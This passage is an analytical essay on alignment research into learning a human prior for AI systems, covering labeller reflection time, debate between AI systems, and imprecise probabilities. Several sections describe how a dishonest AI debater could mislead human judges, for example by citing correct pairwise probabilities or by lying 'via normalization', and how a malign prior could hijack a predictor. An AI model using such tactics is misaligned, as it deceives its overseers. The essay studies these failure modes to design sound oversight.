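Picking the most overrated candidate does no harm if all the candidates really are equally plausible, but it can do harm if one of them is better. If we add one text that is 8 nats more plausible than the rest, it is about 3,000 times as probable as any of them. Its own error is as likely to count against it as for it, while the most overrated of the other million has an error of about 9.7 nats in its favour, so the better text would lose about four times in five.

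More careful judgement reduces this effect. If further thought cut the standard deviation of the errors from 2 nats to 1, the expected error of the winner would fall from 9.7 nats to 4.9, and the better text would almost always win. The amount of reflection can therefore change the result even when labellers would rate a typical text the same way after a minute as after an hour. The search depends on extreme mistakes, and more thought might make these rarer without changing the average rating.

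The assumption of independent normal errors probably makes this too optimistic. Some texts have flaws that almost everyone misses in a minute but finds in an hour, such as the ten sensible equations that together imply unemployment of 104%. A second labeller who spent a minute on that text would usually make the same mistake as the first. If people judge each text for one minute, a powerful search will favour texts whose flaws take longer than a minute to find. Raising the limit to an hour would leave only those whose flaws take more than an hour to find.

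### A text too long to have an opinion about

So far the labeller has been able to read Z. If Z is as large as a library or a network, a person might need an impractically long time to engage with all of it, according to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Even after a month of reflection, nobody has an opinion about how plausible a library is as a whole.

A commenter on Barnes's post wrote that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. For a Z made up of many large claims, the commenter did not know how to assign a prior even in theory. One can't simply judge the parts and combine the results, because the parts may affect one another in arbitrarily complicated ways.

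According to the reply beneath it, nobody has a better prior than the best one an amplified human can produce. If amplified humans decided that the neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. On this view, science mostly supplies more data and better measurements of fit, but scientists still need a prior because infinitely many theories fit any set of data. The reply added that people don't need to calculate the prior of the whole text, only to judge whether a change makes it more or less plausible. It did not settle how serious the problem would be in practice.

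The claim that the best possible prior is an amplified human's "best prior" assumes that such a prior exists. The prior odds might be 3:1 with five levels of helpers and 1:3 with ten. An amplified human can choose to use the network's prior, but a person who is unsure after an hour which prior is better might decide differently after a year.

Judging only changes is a more useful suggestion. Let R be everything in the text except one claim, and let a revision replace the claim c with c′. Then

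$$\frac{P(c' \text{ and } R)}{P(c \text{ and } R)} = \frac{P(c' \mid R)}{P(c \mid R)}$$

The person doesn't have to know the probability of R, which is the hardest part, but they do have to know how R bears on the two claims. They can learn this by reading the relevant pages of the library if there are only a few, but not if thousands of claims each have a small bearing on the answer.

The errors also accumulate along a chain of changes. Turning one text into another may take a thousand revisions. If each judgement is off by 0.1 nats in a random direction, the total error is about 3 nats, but if they are all off in the same direction, it is 100 nats. Judgements about pairs can also be inconsistent. A labeller might rate text A above B, B above C and C above A, each time by 1 nat. No prior has these ratios, so the labeller must give up at least one of the three judgements before longer thought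 can estimate a prior more precisely.

### A thousand claims at 99%

One could instead define the plausibility of a text as the probability that everything in it is true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a single certainly false claim then gives the whole text a probability of zero, and that a text of many independent claims has a very small probability even if each claim is almost certain.

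For a thousand independent claims, each with a probability of 99%, the probability that all are true is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

If the labeller is 99.5% sure of each claim, the answer is about 0.0066, which is 154 times the answer at 99%. Few people could say whether they are 99% or 99.5% sure of an ordinary fact, and the same person could easily give both figures in one week. Yet the difference is 5 nats over the whole text, more than twice the effect of the labeller's change of mind about the wage texts. With 100,000 claims it would be about 500 nats.

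This doesn't necessarily change which text scores highest. If two texts each contain a thousand such claims, the half a percentage point raises both scores by the same amount. The ranking can change when the texts differ in length or when the labeller becomes more confident about the claims in only one of them. A text with a thousand extra claims needs to fit D better by 10 nats to make up for them if the labeller is 99% sure of each, but only by 5 nats if they are 99.5% sure. A little more confidence in ordinary claims can therefore lead to a longer and more detailed Z*.

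A further problem is that the text with the highest score will leave out claims that D never tests. Adding a claim can never make a text more probable. If the claim improves the predictions about D at all, a large enough D will make up for the lost probability, but a claim that bears only on D* doesn't improve them. Similarly, a Z that states probabilities gets the best score on matters unrelated to anything in D by repeating what the labeller already believed.

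In the wage forecast example, if D covers only towns that automated a factory, Z* may contain nothing about what happens when machines can do most office work. The labeller who answers D* then has to rely on their own opinion, which depends on how long they think at that point. If they hurry and answer in a minute, a month of carefully judging the prior of Z would not make up for it.

### Four huskies and a tomato

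Real texts rarely consist of independent claims. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving argues that the connections between claims are the main obstacle to working out the prior of a large Z. Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote these notes in 2021, and Evan Hubinger later published them with his own comments and objections from Rohin Shah.

Irving imagines Z as a network that produces statements when asked. It might produce four sentences that describe a husky, in slightly different words, as a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, and a fifth saying that tomatoes are usually red. He supposes that each sentence has a probability of about 0.9. The four husky sentences are almost certain to be true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is still about 0.9. Adding the tomato sentence reduces the joint probability to about 0.8, because its truth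 has little to do with the truth of the others.

Someone who treated all five sentences as independent would get 0.59. With a hundred paraphrases of the husky sentence, they would get 0.00003 instead of 0.9. Irving warns that a dishonest debater could exploit this mistake to make a good text look far too improbable, by choosing claims that seem independent but aren't. A labeller who thinks for longer is more likely to notice that two claims depend on the same fact, so the text's apparent probability may rise with reflection even though their opinion of each claim stays the same.

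Irving's main argument is that a neural network may not allow the natural remedy, which is to sort the statements into two groups, one for huskies and one for tomatoes, and treat the groups as independent. Networks often represent sentences as points in a continuous space. One can move in small steps from the point for a husky to the point for a tomato, and the network will produce a sentence at each step. Neighbouring sentences are closely related and the two ends are nearly independent, but there is no obvious place to divide them.

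This also means we can't count on each statement depending on only a few others. Taking smaller steps yields as many closely related sentences as we like, at least until the network can produce no new ones. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that produced sequences like Irving's, but messier. Between two unrelated sentences, their model produced "i can't do it" followed immediately by "i can do it". If Z contained both as plain claims, its probability would be zero. Attaching a probability to each statement would avoid this, but would make the prior of Z as a whole even harder to define.

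### Three claims about a die

Irving suggests that people judge long books by reasoning about a few statements at a time, and he hoped that some version of this could work for Z. Under what he calls the n-way assumption, the probability of the whole text can be computed from the probabilities of all groups of n statements. With n = 2, for example, people would judge only single statements and pairs. This is enough for some mathematical objects, such as quantities that follow a joint normal distribution, because their averages, spreads and pairwise correlations determine the probability of every combination. Irving says he doesn't know how to state a suitable version of the assumption for text.

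*Notes on Learning the Prior* gives a counterexample showing that the assumption doesn't always hold. Someone rolls a four-sided die, and each of two short texts makes three claims about the result.

| Claims in the text | Each claim | Any two claims | All three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the die lands on 1, everything in the upper text is true, but no result makes everything in the lower text true. Yet a person who checks the claims only one or two at a time will find the same probabilities for both texts. A dishonest debater could cite those correct figures to support a false claim about the whole.

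Larger groups don't solve the problem. Suppose a text makes ten claims about nine fair coin tosses. Nine of the claims are that each coin landed heads, and the tenth is that the number of heads is odd. Any nine of these claims have a 1 in 512 probability of all being true, and so do all ten, because nine is odd. A second text makes the same claims but replaces "odd" with "even". Any nine of its claims still have a 1 in 512 probability of all being true, but all ten can't be true together. A labeller with time to compare only nine claims at once would rate the two texts equally, while one with time to compare all ten would rule out the second.

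So n is a reflection condition, like the time limit. A prior built from pairs can differ from one built from groups of ten even if the labeller never changes their mind about any single claim or pair. It is hard to know how often this would matter. Claims in a real text will rarely be arranged as neatly as the claims about the die, and a network trained only to describe huskies has no particular reason to produce such an arrangement. But the search rewards texts that seem more plausible than they are, and a text can seem that way if its contradictions appear only when ten claims are judged together.

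### Debating the probability of a library

Shah thought that ordinary debate could estimate the prior of a long text. In his example, one AI system claims that Z has probability 10<sup>−30</sup>, because the first half has probability 10<sup>−13</sup> and the second half has probability 10<sup>−17</sup> if the first is true. Its opponent accepts the figure for the first half but puts the second at 10<sup>−11</sup>, which makes the total 10<sup>−24</sup>. They split the second half again and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, such as whether a husky is a type of dog, and the human judges only that sentence.

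Repeatedly halving the disputed part of a text with a million sentences takes only about twenty splits. The laws of probability allow this, provided that each probability is conditional on the rest of the text. Irving's objection concerns this condition. If the human looks at only one or two statements at the end, the procedure seems to require that pairs contain all the relevant information. In the die example, the debate might end with the claim "2 or 3". Its probability is 1/2 given "1 or 2", 1/2 given "1 or 3", and zero given both.

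Shah replied that the debaters could keep arguing about the sentence and quote the relevant parts of Z, as they might quote from any other large source, so the human needn't settle the last step at a glance. If that were impossible, he thought, debate about ordinary questions should be impossible too. Irving disagreed, because a method that lets people check the answers to some questions need not work for all of them. He had tried and failed to imagine a form of these debates that people could judge accurately. He took this as some evidence that no such method exists, or at least that finding one would take work.

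Shah's reply seems right for the die, because an honest debater could quote both earlier claims and the contradiction would be obvious. The reply is less convincing if the relevant information is spread over thousands of statements, each changing the probability slightly. No short quotation would then represent them, and the judge's conclusion would depend on how many statements they had time to hear.

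Debates about separate parts of a text can also lead to inconsistent probabilities. Irving describes a trick he calls lying "via normalization". Suppose Z has to include a probability for each of a hundred possible values for the share of office work that machines will do in 2040. In each debate about one value, a system argues persuasively for 5%. Each figure looks reasonable on its own, but together they add up to 500%. A judge who sees only a few of the values would not notice.

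People make similar mistakes even when no dishonest system misleads them, as Tversky and Koehler's students did when judging causes of death. If labellers judge a long text in pieces, the number of pieces may affect the text's prior as much as the time they spend on each piece.

Irving thinks a working version of Christiano's scheme would have to estimate the total, for example by sampling many of the hundred values and lowering them if they add up to too much. Hubinger suggested letting a debater point out that its opponent would have given an inconsistent answer to a different question. He added that, in a related method of his own, such a check can't correct an inconsistency that is spread too widely for anyone to show to a human.

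Irving and Shah also disagreed about how much a slightly false assumption matters. Shah expected that a sufficiently capable system would eventually find arguments that exploit the difference between the n-way assumption and the truth, so n might have to grow as systems became more capable. Irving compared the assumption to rounding in computer arithmetic. Rounding makes almost every calculation slightly wrong, but for well-designed calculations mathematicians can prove a limit on the error, so no opponent, however clever, can find an input that exceeds it. He argued that a safety margin might similarly cover the errors from judging statements in small groups.

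A margin of this kind works only if the error is limited, but the score uses logarithms, which can make the error infinite. For the lower text about the die, a method that uses only pairs might return 1/4 when the true probability is 0. The logarithm of 1/4 is about −1.4 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so no finite margin covers the difference. *Notes on Learning the Prior* therefore proposes classifying the arrangements of claims that cause such failures. Developers could then try to keep these arrangements out of Z, or prove that whenever a debater exploits one, the opponent has a much simpler argument that exposes it.

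## Can the amount of reflection be fixed, or its effect removed?

When two background texts fit the data equally well, an hour of reflection can move the machine's forecast from 0.9 to 0.2. A developer who expects such cases can choose an amount of reflection and justify the choice, or try to make the forecast independent of the amount. Researchers have suggested ways to do both, often while working on a related problem.

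### A year in a sealed room

The simplest remedy is to specify the conditions for reflection. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an essay about machines that learn by prediction, describes a person who thinks for a year in a sealed room and then sends out an answer. A machine predicts the answer before the year begins, so other people can act on it without waiting. The essay uses this set-up to explore how such predictions could go wrong, not to define a prior, but it could be used for that too. A labeller's prior for a text would be the probability they would give it after a year in the room.

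The room separates reflection from data better than most experiments on thinking time do. The labeller receives no news inside, so any change of mind comes from thought. But a labeller who remembers the events in D before entering will probably still remember them afterwards. The setup also has to specify whether the room contains a calculator or a library.

Nothing in a person's beliefs makes a year the standard amount of reflection rather than a day. A defender of fixing the amount can reply that every measurement has standard conditions. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C at an altitude of 2,000 metres. Nothing about water makes sea level the standard, but we still say that water has a boiling point.

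This comparison is of limited help. Physicists know how the boiling point changes with pressure, so someone who measures it on a mountain can calculate the figure for sea level, and the choice of standard is only a matter of convenience. But nobody knows how to convert the probability a labeller gives after a day into the one they would give after a year. If one laboratory stipulates a day and another a year, their machines may give different forecasts about wages, and neither laboratory can convert its forecast to the other's period. They could at least test both periods on a sample of texts. The stipulation does no harm where the answers agree, but where they differ, the laboratories need a reason to prefer one period beyond its being called the standard.

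Christiano's scheme needs too many judgements for a labeller to spend a year alone on each, so a machine would have to predict most of them, using a prior of its own. The essay describes what could go wrong if that is the universal prior. A distant civilisation that wanted to influence the decision could build many copies of the machine, feed them the same inputs and choose what comes next. A predictor that gave this possibility enough weight might output the civilisation's message instead of the person's answer. One proposed fix gives more weight to copies whose predictions affect more of the universe, but someone would have to know which parts of the universe matter before the machine had learned anything.

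The approach is circular even if one doubts the distant civilisation scenario. Developers wanted to replace the machine's prior with a human's, but they need a machine with a good prior to find out what the human would say.

### Thinking without end

If no finite period is special, one could let the person think for as long as they like. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe such a standard in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They imagine a person who has help avoiding their biases, access to all the knowledge in the world and an arbitrarily long time to think. An AI system would be aligned if it gave the same answers as this person. Philosophers call the person's final state reflective equilibrium.

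Irving and Askell defined good answers, and their definition needs a change before it can define a prior. Someone would have to withhold D and everything that reveals its contents, which for a large D might be most of recent history.

Irving and Askell think it is unclear whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for real people. They cite the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that a human being is a perfectly rational creature inside an error-prone shell. If he is right, removing a person's errors may not leave a single answer. Irving and Askell also expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing at reflective equilibrium, although each person could still have a single equilibrium of their own.

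That limit can depend on the order in which thoughts occur, even for someone who makes no mistakes. Suppose a labeller starts at even odds on a theory and adds up the weights of the considerations they think of, measured in nats. The weights are 1 in favour, 1/2 against, 1/3 in favour, 1/4 against, and so on without end. In that order the total approaches ln 2, which means odds of 2 to 1 and a probability of 67%. Now suppose that two considerations against the theory occur to the labeller after each one in favour:

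$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6} - \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$$

The probability now approaches 59%, even though the labeller has still given every consideration its proper weight exactly once. Bernhard Riemann proved that reordering a series like this can produce any total, so an adviser who controlled only the order could lead the labeller towards any probability between 0 and 1.

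The order of the considerations doesn't affect the limit if they run out or their weights shrink fast enough. For example, if each weight is half the size of the last, the total is 2/3 of a nat in every order. But nobody knows whether considerations about future wages run out or shrink that fast. Watching the labeller wouldn't settle this, because any finite record of answers is compatible with any limit. Someone who has said 67% for ten years could still be at the start of a long decline.

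Another question is which later opinions should count. In *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), Demski proposes deferring only to the results of legitimate reasoning, and lists several dozen features that would make reasoning more legitimate, such as being logically valid, having simple assumptions, and surviving attempts to disprove it. One could then define a person's prior as the opinions they would reach if every step of their reasoning were legitimate.

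One feature on the list, however, is that the reasoning starts from a prior close to human priors, or to priors that humans justifiably endorse, so defining the human prior by legitimacy requires already knowing something about human priors. A commenter added that people hold conflicting notions of legitimacy, which could lead them to different final states. The commenter advised making choices that seem legitimate now, and perhaps picking a method that will reliably settle on a final state, while accepting that a slightly different method would settle on a different one. That may be the best anyone can do, but it doesn't define a unique prior.

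### A prior no hidden reasoner can beat

Christiano's own standard is that a prior should be competitive, meaning that no reasoner the system could find among its own hypotheses should predictably do better than it. He expects a system with a worse prior to shift towards whatever works better, so a competitive prior is also stable. He compares this with the idea that the world is a rational agent's dream, which seems absurd partly because there is no reason to think the agent would give the real world a higher probability than the right prior does, so adding the agent explains nothing.

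This standard can provide a reason to stop thinking. Suppose that having to describe a rival reasoner lowers its log prior probability by K nats, and that the rival predicts each item in D better by an average of g nats. The rival then overtakes the original reasoner after about K/g items. If its description takes 2,000 characters, like the interpreter for the clumsy programming language, K is about 8,300. If people who think for an hour predict each item better by 0.001 nats than people who think for a minute, a reasoner that imitates the hour of thought would overtake one that imitates the minute after about 8.3 million items. If D contains a billion items, further reflection stops mattering by this standard once the remaining gain is below about eight millionths of a nat per item.

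But the standard can't distinguish between priors that predict D equally well. The priors a person reaches for the two wage texts after a minute and after an hour of reflection can both meet it, although they lead to forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2.

The standard would replace the human prior with whatever predicts best if "better" simply meant a higher score on D. The snow rule for huskies would then be as good as the rule about the dog. Christiano avoids this by using our endorsed prior to judge the competition, but he calls that prior inaccessible, so it's hard to see how anyone could consult it.

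The most charitable reading is that people can recognise an improvement without knowing the ideal. A chess player may see that one move is better than another without knowing the best move. Someone who adopts improvements they recognise still has a prior of their own, much as a student who learns statistics does. Christiano's scheme fits this reading, since it trains the networks to match people's judgement rather than the data. The problem with the wage texts remains, because people who have thought for different lengths of time may disagree about which odds are the improvement.

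How much the standard demands depends on how often hidden reasoners would win. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) concedes that they have one real advantage. The classic universal prior doesn't include the assumption that the machine using it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, and a reasoner that assumes this can predict better. But the hidden reasoner would have to come from a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves fairly quickly, has a lot of computing power and cares about influencing other universes. The essay concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. If so, developers could meet the standard more easily, but it would also exclude fewer priors and be less useful for choosing an amount of reflection.

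### Keeping every acceptable prior

A developer who can't choose between the prior a person gives after a minute's reflection and the one they give after an hour's could keep both. Mahtani cites the philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley, among others, for the idea that a range can represent someone's confidence better than a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a family of such models, which statisticians, psychologists and economists also use. One common version represents a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions.

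Here the set would contain one prior for each acceptable amount of reflection, and the machine would rely only on conclusions that hold under every one of those priors. The philosopher Seamus Bradley offers some support for this. He proposes that rational degrees of belief shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a situation, and argues that some imprecise models meet this requirement better than ordinary probabilities do.

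For the wage forecast, the set gives a range from 0.2 to 0.9. If D favoured the optimistic text by 5 nats and the machine averaged over texts, the range would be only about one percentage point wide, and the machine could behave almost as if it had one prior. The width of the range shows how much the choice of reflection affects a particular answer, which a single number would not show.

When the range is wide, the machine may be unable to recommend anything. Suppose a government is choosing among three policies, with invented values of 100 for being fully prepared, 40 for a compromise and 0 for being unprepared.

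| Policy | Expected value if the chance of a rise is 0.9 | Expected value if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for higher wages | 90 | 20 |
| Prepare for lower wages | 10 | 80 |
| Compromise | 40 | 40 |

No policy is best on both priors. Levi's rule permits any option that is best on at least one prior in the set, so it permits the first two policies and excludes the compromise. Walley's rule, which Bradley describes as more permissive, excludes an option only if some single alternative is better on every prior, so it permits all three. A rule that compares worst cases selects the compromise. The government now has to choose one of these rules instead of an amount of reflection.

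Worst-case reasoning can also make the machine always do nothing, because a large enough set will contain some prior that predicts disaster from every action. Irving and Askell are fairly relaxed about inaction because they think people can delay and deliberate further in most cases that matter for long-term safety, though they note that a driver whose brakes have failed must dodge one way or the other. Delay is less neutral for wages, because workers may lose their jobs while the government waits.

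In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people never have ranges of probabilities. In his example, someone announces two bets and then offers them one after the other. In a version about wages, the first bet wins $15 if wages rise and loses $10 if they don't, and the second loses $10 if wages rise and wins $15 if they don't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

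| | Value if the chance of a rise is 0.9 | Value if it is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on a rise | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Bet against a rise | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |

A person who accepts a bet only if it looks good on every prior will refuse both bets and miss a guaranteed $5. A person with a single probability will accept at least one, because the first is worth taking above 40% and the second below 60%. Averaging over the texts doesn't prevent this loss either, because one forecast is then 37.5%, still below 40%, and the other is 72.5%, still above 60%.

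*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also defends imprecision against Elga. One way out is to compare whole plans. Taking both bets pays $5 more than refusing both on every prior, so a person who knows both are coming can rule out refusing both. But someone who has refused the first bet must then take the second, even though nothing about wages has changed and refusing the second would have been permissible if it were the only bet offered. This would be a strange constraint on a person, but developers might be able to build it into a machine.

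Using the midpoint of each range would restore a single number for each outcome, but those numbers may not add up to 100%. Suppose a labeller gives 60% to wages rising after thinking for a minute, 60% to wages falling after an hour, and 60% to wages staying the same after a month, each time splitting the remaining 40% equally between the other two outcomes. Every outcome then has a range from 20% to 60%, so the three midpoints are each 40% and add up to 120%. Elga first wrote that rules like this make people bet as if they had precise probabilities. He later corrected this, crediting an example by the philosopher Sarah Moss, and concluded that the midpoint rule was even worse than he had claimed.

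The debate continues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that takes its title from Elga's paper and agrees with him. Its author therefore isn't worried by an argument that altruists have no impartial justification for preferring any action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities. The argument would extend the government's indecision about wages to every choice anyone makes.

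Someone must also decide which priors belong in the set. Including every probability strictly between 0 and 1 would be a mistake, because evidence would then never narrow the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 multiplies all the odds in the set by six, but if the odds included every positive number before, they still do afterward.

With even a modest set of priors, a true report can turn a precise belief into a vague one. Suppose someone who knows whether wages will rise tosses a fair coin out of sight. They report that either the coin landed heads and wages will rise, or it landed tails and they won't. Before the report, the chance of heads was exactly 50%. Now it equals the chance that wages will rise, which ranges from 20% to 90% across the set. This effect is called dilation, and critics often hold it against imprecise probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion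 Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion count as rational in a substantially broader class of theories, which makes dilation a weaker reason to reject sets of priors in particular. A developer would still need to expect that adding good data to D may sometimes widen a forecast.

### Treating no report as final

Demski's 2020 research agenda, *Learning Normativity*, starts from how children learn to speak. The speech they hear contains mistakes, the adults who correct them are sometimes wrong, and no linguist can state all the rules of grammar. Children learn correct usage anyway, and some end up speaking better than their teachers. Demski wants machines to learn good reasoning the same way, from many kinds of evidence that they never fully trust.

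He thinks that learning a prior from people would get a machine 99% of the way, but people don't perfectly endorse their own reactions. On his approach, a labeller's quick judgement of a text, the same labeller's judgement after an hour, and a later complaint that the question was misleading would each be evidence about the right prior.

The result depends on how the machine uses these reports. Suppose it starts at even odds between the wage texts, and a labeller gives the optimistic one 75% after a minute and 25% after an hour. If the machine adopts each figure as its own, each new answer replaces the last, even if it is careless. Demski sees an advantage in virtual evidence, which specifies how strongly a report counts but not what the final probability should be. If the two reports count as 3:1 and 1:3 evidence for the optimistic text, they cancel and leave it at 50%. If the machine later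 learns that quick judgements deserve only half as much weight, measured in nats, the probability falls to 37%.

The developer then doesn't need to choose one time limit, but the machine has to learn how far to trust each kind of reflection. For example, Demski would like it to notice that his feedback gets worse just before lunch. It could learn this by comparing reports with outcomes, where outcomes are available. A theory about wages in an unprecedented economy has no outcomes to check against, so the machine would need people's opinions about which of their opinions to trust, and then opinions about those opinions. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up, accepts that people can give explicit feedback on only a limited number of these levels, so the machine would have to apply what it learns at one level to others.

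Demski tried to design such a system using quantilizers. A quantilizer takes options from a source that is normally safe and picks at random from the few per cent that score best, which limits the harm a mistaken score can do. In his design, quantilizers also choose the scores, safe sources and percentages that other quantilizers use, until another round would make no difference. He considers the design's most significant failure to be that it can't reinterpret feedback once it has been entered. So it couldn't decide later that a minute's judgement had counted for too much, as the wage example requires.

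The amount of reflection still matters in the details. Demski told a reader that a stable result isn't enough, because the stability should come from sufficiently humanlike deliberation. He said that one way to keep a tree of helpers from producing strange results is to give it a limited budget or a chance of stopping at random. If each person in the tree thinks of three questions for helpers, and each question has a 30% chance of going ahead, the tree will contain 10 people on average, or 100 if the chance is 33%.

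People could also give feedback on the budget. A reader suggested aiming for a mechanism so good that no one can expect to find a better one. Demski agreed, because anyone who could say what a better mechanism did could tell the machine, which would take it into account. This resembles Christiano's competitive standard, with human criticism in place of the hidden reasoner. It also gives reflection a natural stopping point, when nobody has a correction left to make. But two groups who made different corrections might reach that point with different priors.

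### Modelling the gaps

A labeller who gives 75% to "1,003 is prime" has beliefs that no coherent prior can represent. Tamsin Leake's epistemic state prior is an attempt to represent such beliefs with a probability distribution over the states of belief a person might be in. Each state assigns a probability to a sentence as written, at a particular moment, so "1,003 is prime" and "no whole number from 2 to 31 divides 1,003" can have different probabilities even though they are equivalent. The person makes claims about their own beliefs, and the machine infers the rest.

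Leake assumes that people perfectly obey a few very simple rules, such as treating "A and B" the same as "B and A", but not rules that amount to real reasoning. Beyond those rules, the model would pull a person's beliefs towards consistency without requiring it. One suggestion is to count the steps of inference between a person's beliefs and a given conclusion. Another is to estimate how much a person's beliefs typically change from one second to the next.

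A working model of this kind could supply the conversion rule that the sealed room lacks. For example, the ten equations together imply unemployment of 104%. If finding the contradiction takes twelve steps and a typical labeller needs two minutes for each, the model would predict that they accept the text after a minute and reject it after an hour. Developers could then collect quick judgements and calculate the slow ones. This would probably work best where further thought means deduction. Thinking about future wages also brings up memories and analogies, and counting steps won't predict which ones.

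The model still contains a different state of belief for each second, so someone has to choose which second to use. Leake's intended application is a program that lets users talk to a simulated past version of themselves who has reflected for a very long time, much like the person in the sealed room.

The proposal is still only a sketch. Leake describes most of the mathematics as provisional and is unsure how to combine conflicting assumptions. Weighting rules of inference by their simplicity could also bring back something like the universal prior, which Leake was trying to avoid. One reader asked whether the whole approach would fail if users made a fundamental mistake that wasn't obvious. This is a fair question, since the machine would rely on what people say about their own beliefs.

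### Asking for less than a prior

Choosing between two texts requires much less than a complete prior. If one text fits D better by d nats, the person only has to judge whether the other is more than e<sup>d</sup> times as plausible a priori. For a difference of 5 nats, the threshold is about 148, so the labeller comparing the wage texts would give the same answer after a minute as after an hour.

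Developers could therefore measure the fit first and ask people only the questions it doesn't settle. They could accept a minute's thought when the answer is far from the threshold and ask for more when it is close. This would save a lot of reflection, but it wouldn't help with exact ties.

In a 2020 reply to Christiano, Hubinger suggested relying on checks of the machine's answers. He thought the scheme's real strength was that people can verify any answer to a question in D* by asking what a person with access to Z* would say. By checking a random sample, they can estimate how good the answers are on average. For example, if 300 random checks find no faults, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the answers are faulty.

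Hubinger acknowledged that one can conclude little from this about the worst case. A reader of Christiano's proposal had imagined a machine that gives N answers in training and ten times as many in use. Each answer has a 1 in 10N chance of being catastrophic. The machine has a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers in training, and a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

Shah objected that a person's checks depend on their state, since they may give different answers when hungry. Hubinger replied that people should reject any answer if the reasons for it depend on the checker's hunger or on how much time has passed. One could extend this to reflection by rejecting every answer that a checker would accept after a minute but not after an hour, or the reverse. The machine would then give no answer in those cases, much as it would with a set of priors.

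The checks also come too late to remove the prior's influence. A checker who takes the optimistic text as given will confirm a forecast of 0.9, and one who takes the pessimistic text as given will confirm 0.2. Both may have checked carefully and answered correctly for their text. Checking can show that a network has departed from Z*, but not that labellers would have chosen a different Z* after more thought.

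Developers could try sets of priors and threshold questions without waiting for a new theory. Both methods would show where the amount of reflection matters, but developers would still have to decide what to do in those cases.

| Remedy | Does what it defines exist? | Is it unique? | Is it practicable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulated conditions | Yes, if the person could complete the reflection | Only once someone has chosen the conditions | Yes for a day, but a year requires a machine to predict most answers |
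| Limit of reflection | Unknown | Only if the order of thoughts has no lasting effect | No, because nobody can observe the limit |
| Competitive standard | Probably | No, since priors that tie on D can all qualify | Partly, because people can test performance on D but not on D* |
| Set of priors | Yes, once someone lists the acceptable conditions | One set for each list | Yes, with indecision where the priors disagree |
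| Continual correction | There is always a current version, but perhaps no final one | No, different corrections may lead to different priors | Not yet, since the trial design can't reinterpret feedback |
| Model of a person's beliefs | Unknown | At best, one state of belief for each moment | Not yet, since the mathematics is only a sketch |
| Comparisons and checks | Yes, but they give less than a full prior | Only where every acceptable amount of reflection gives the same answer | Yes, except near ties |
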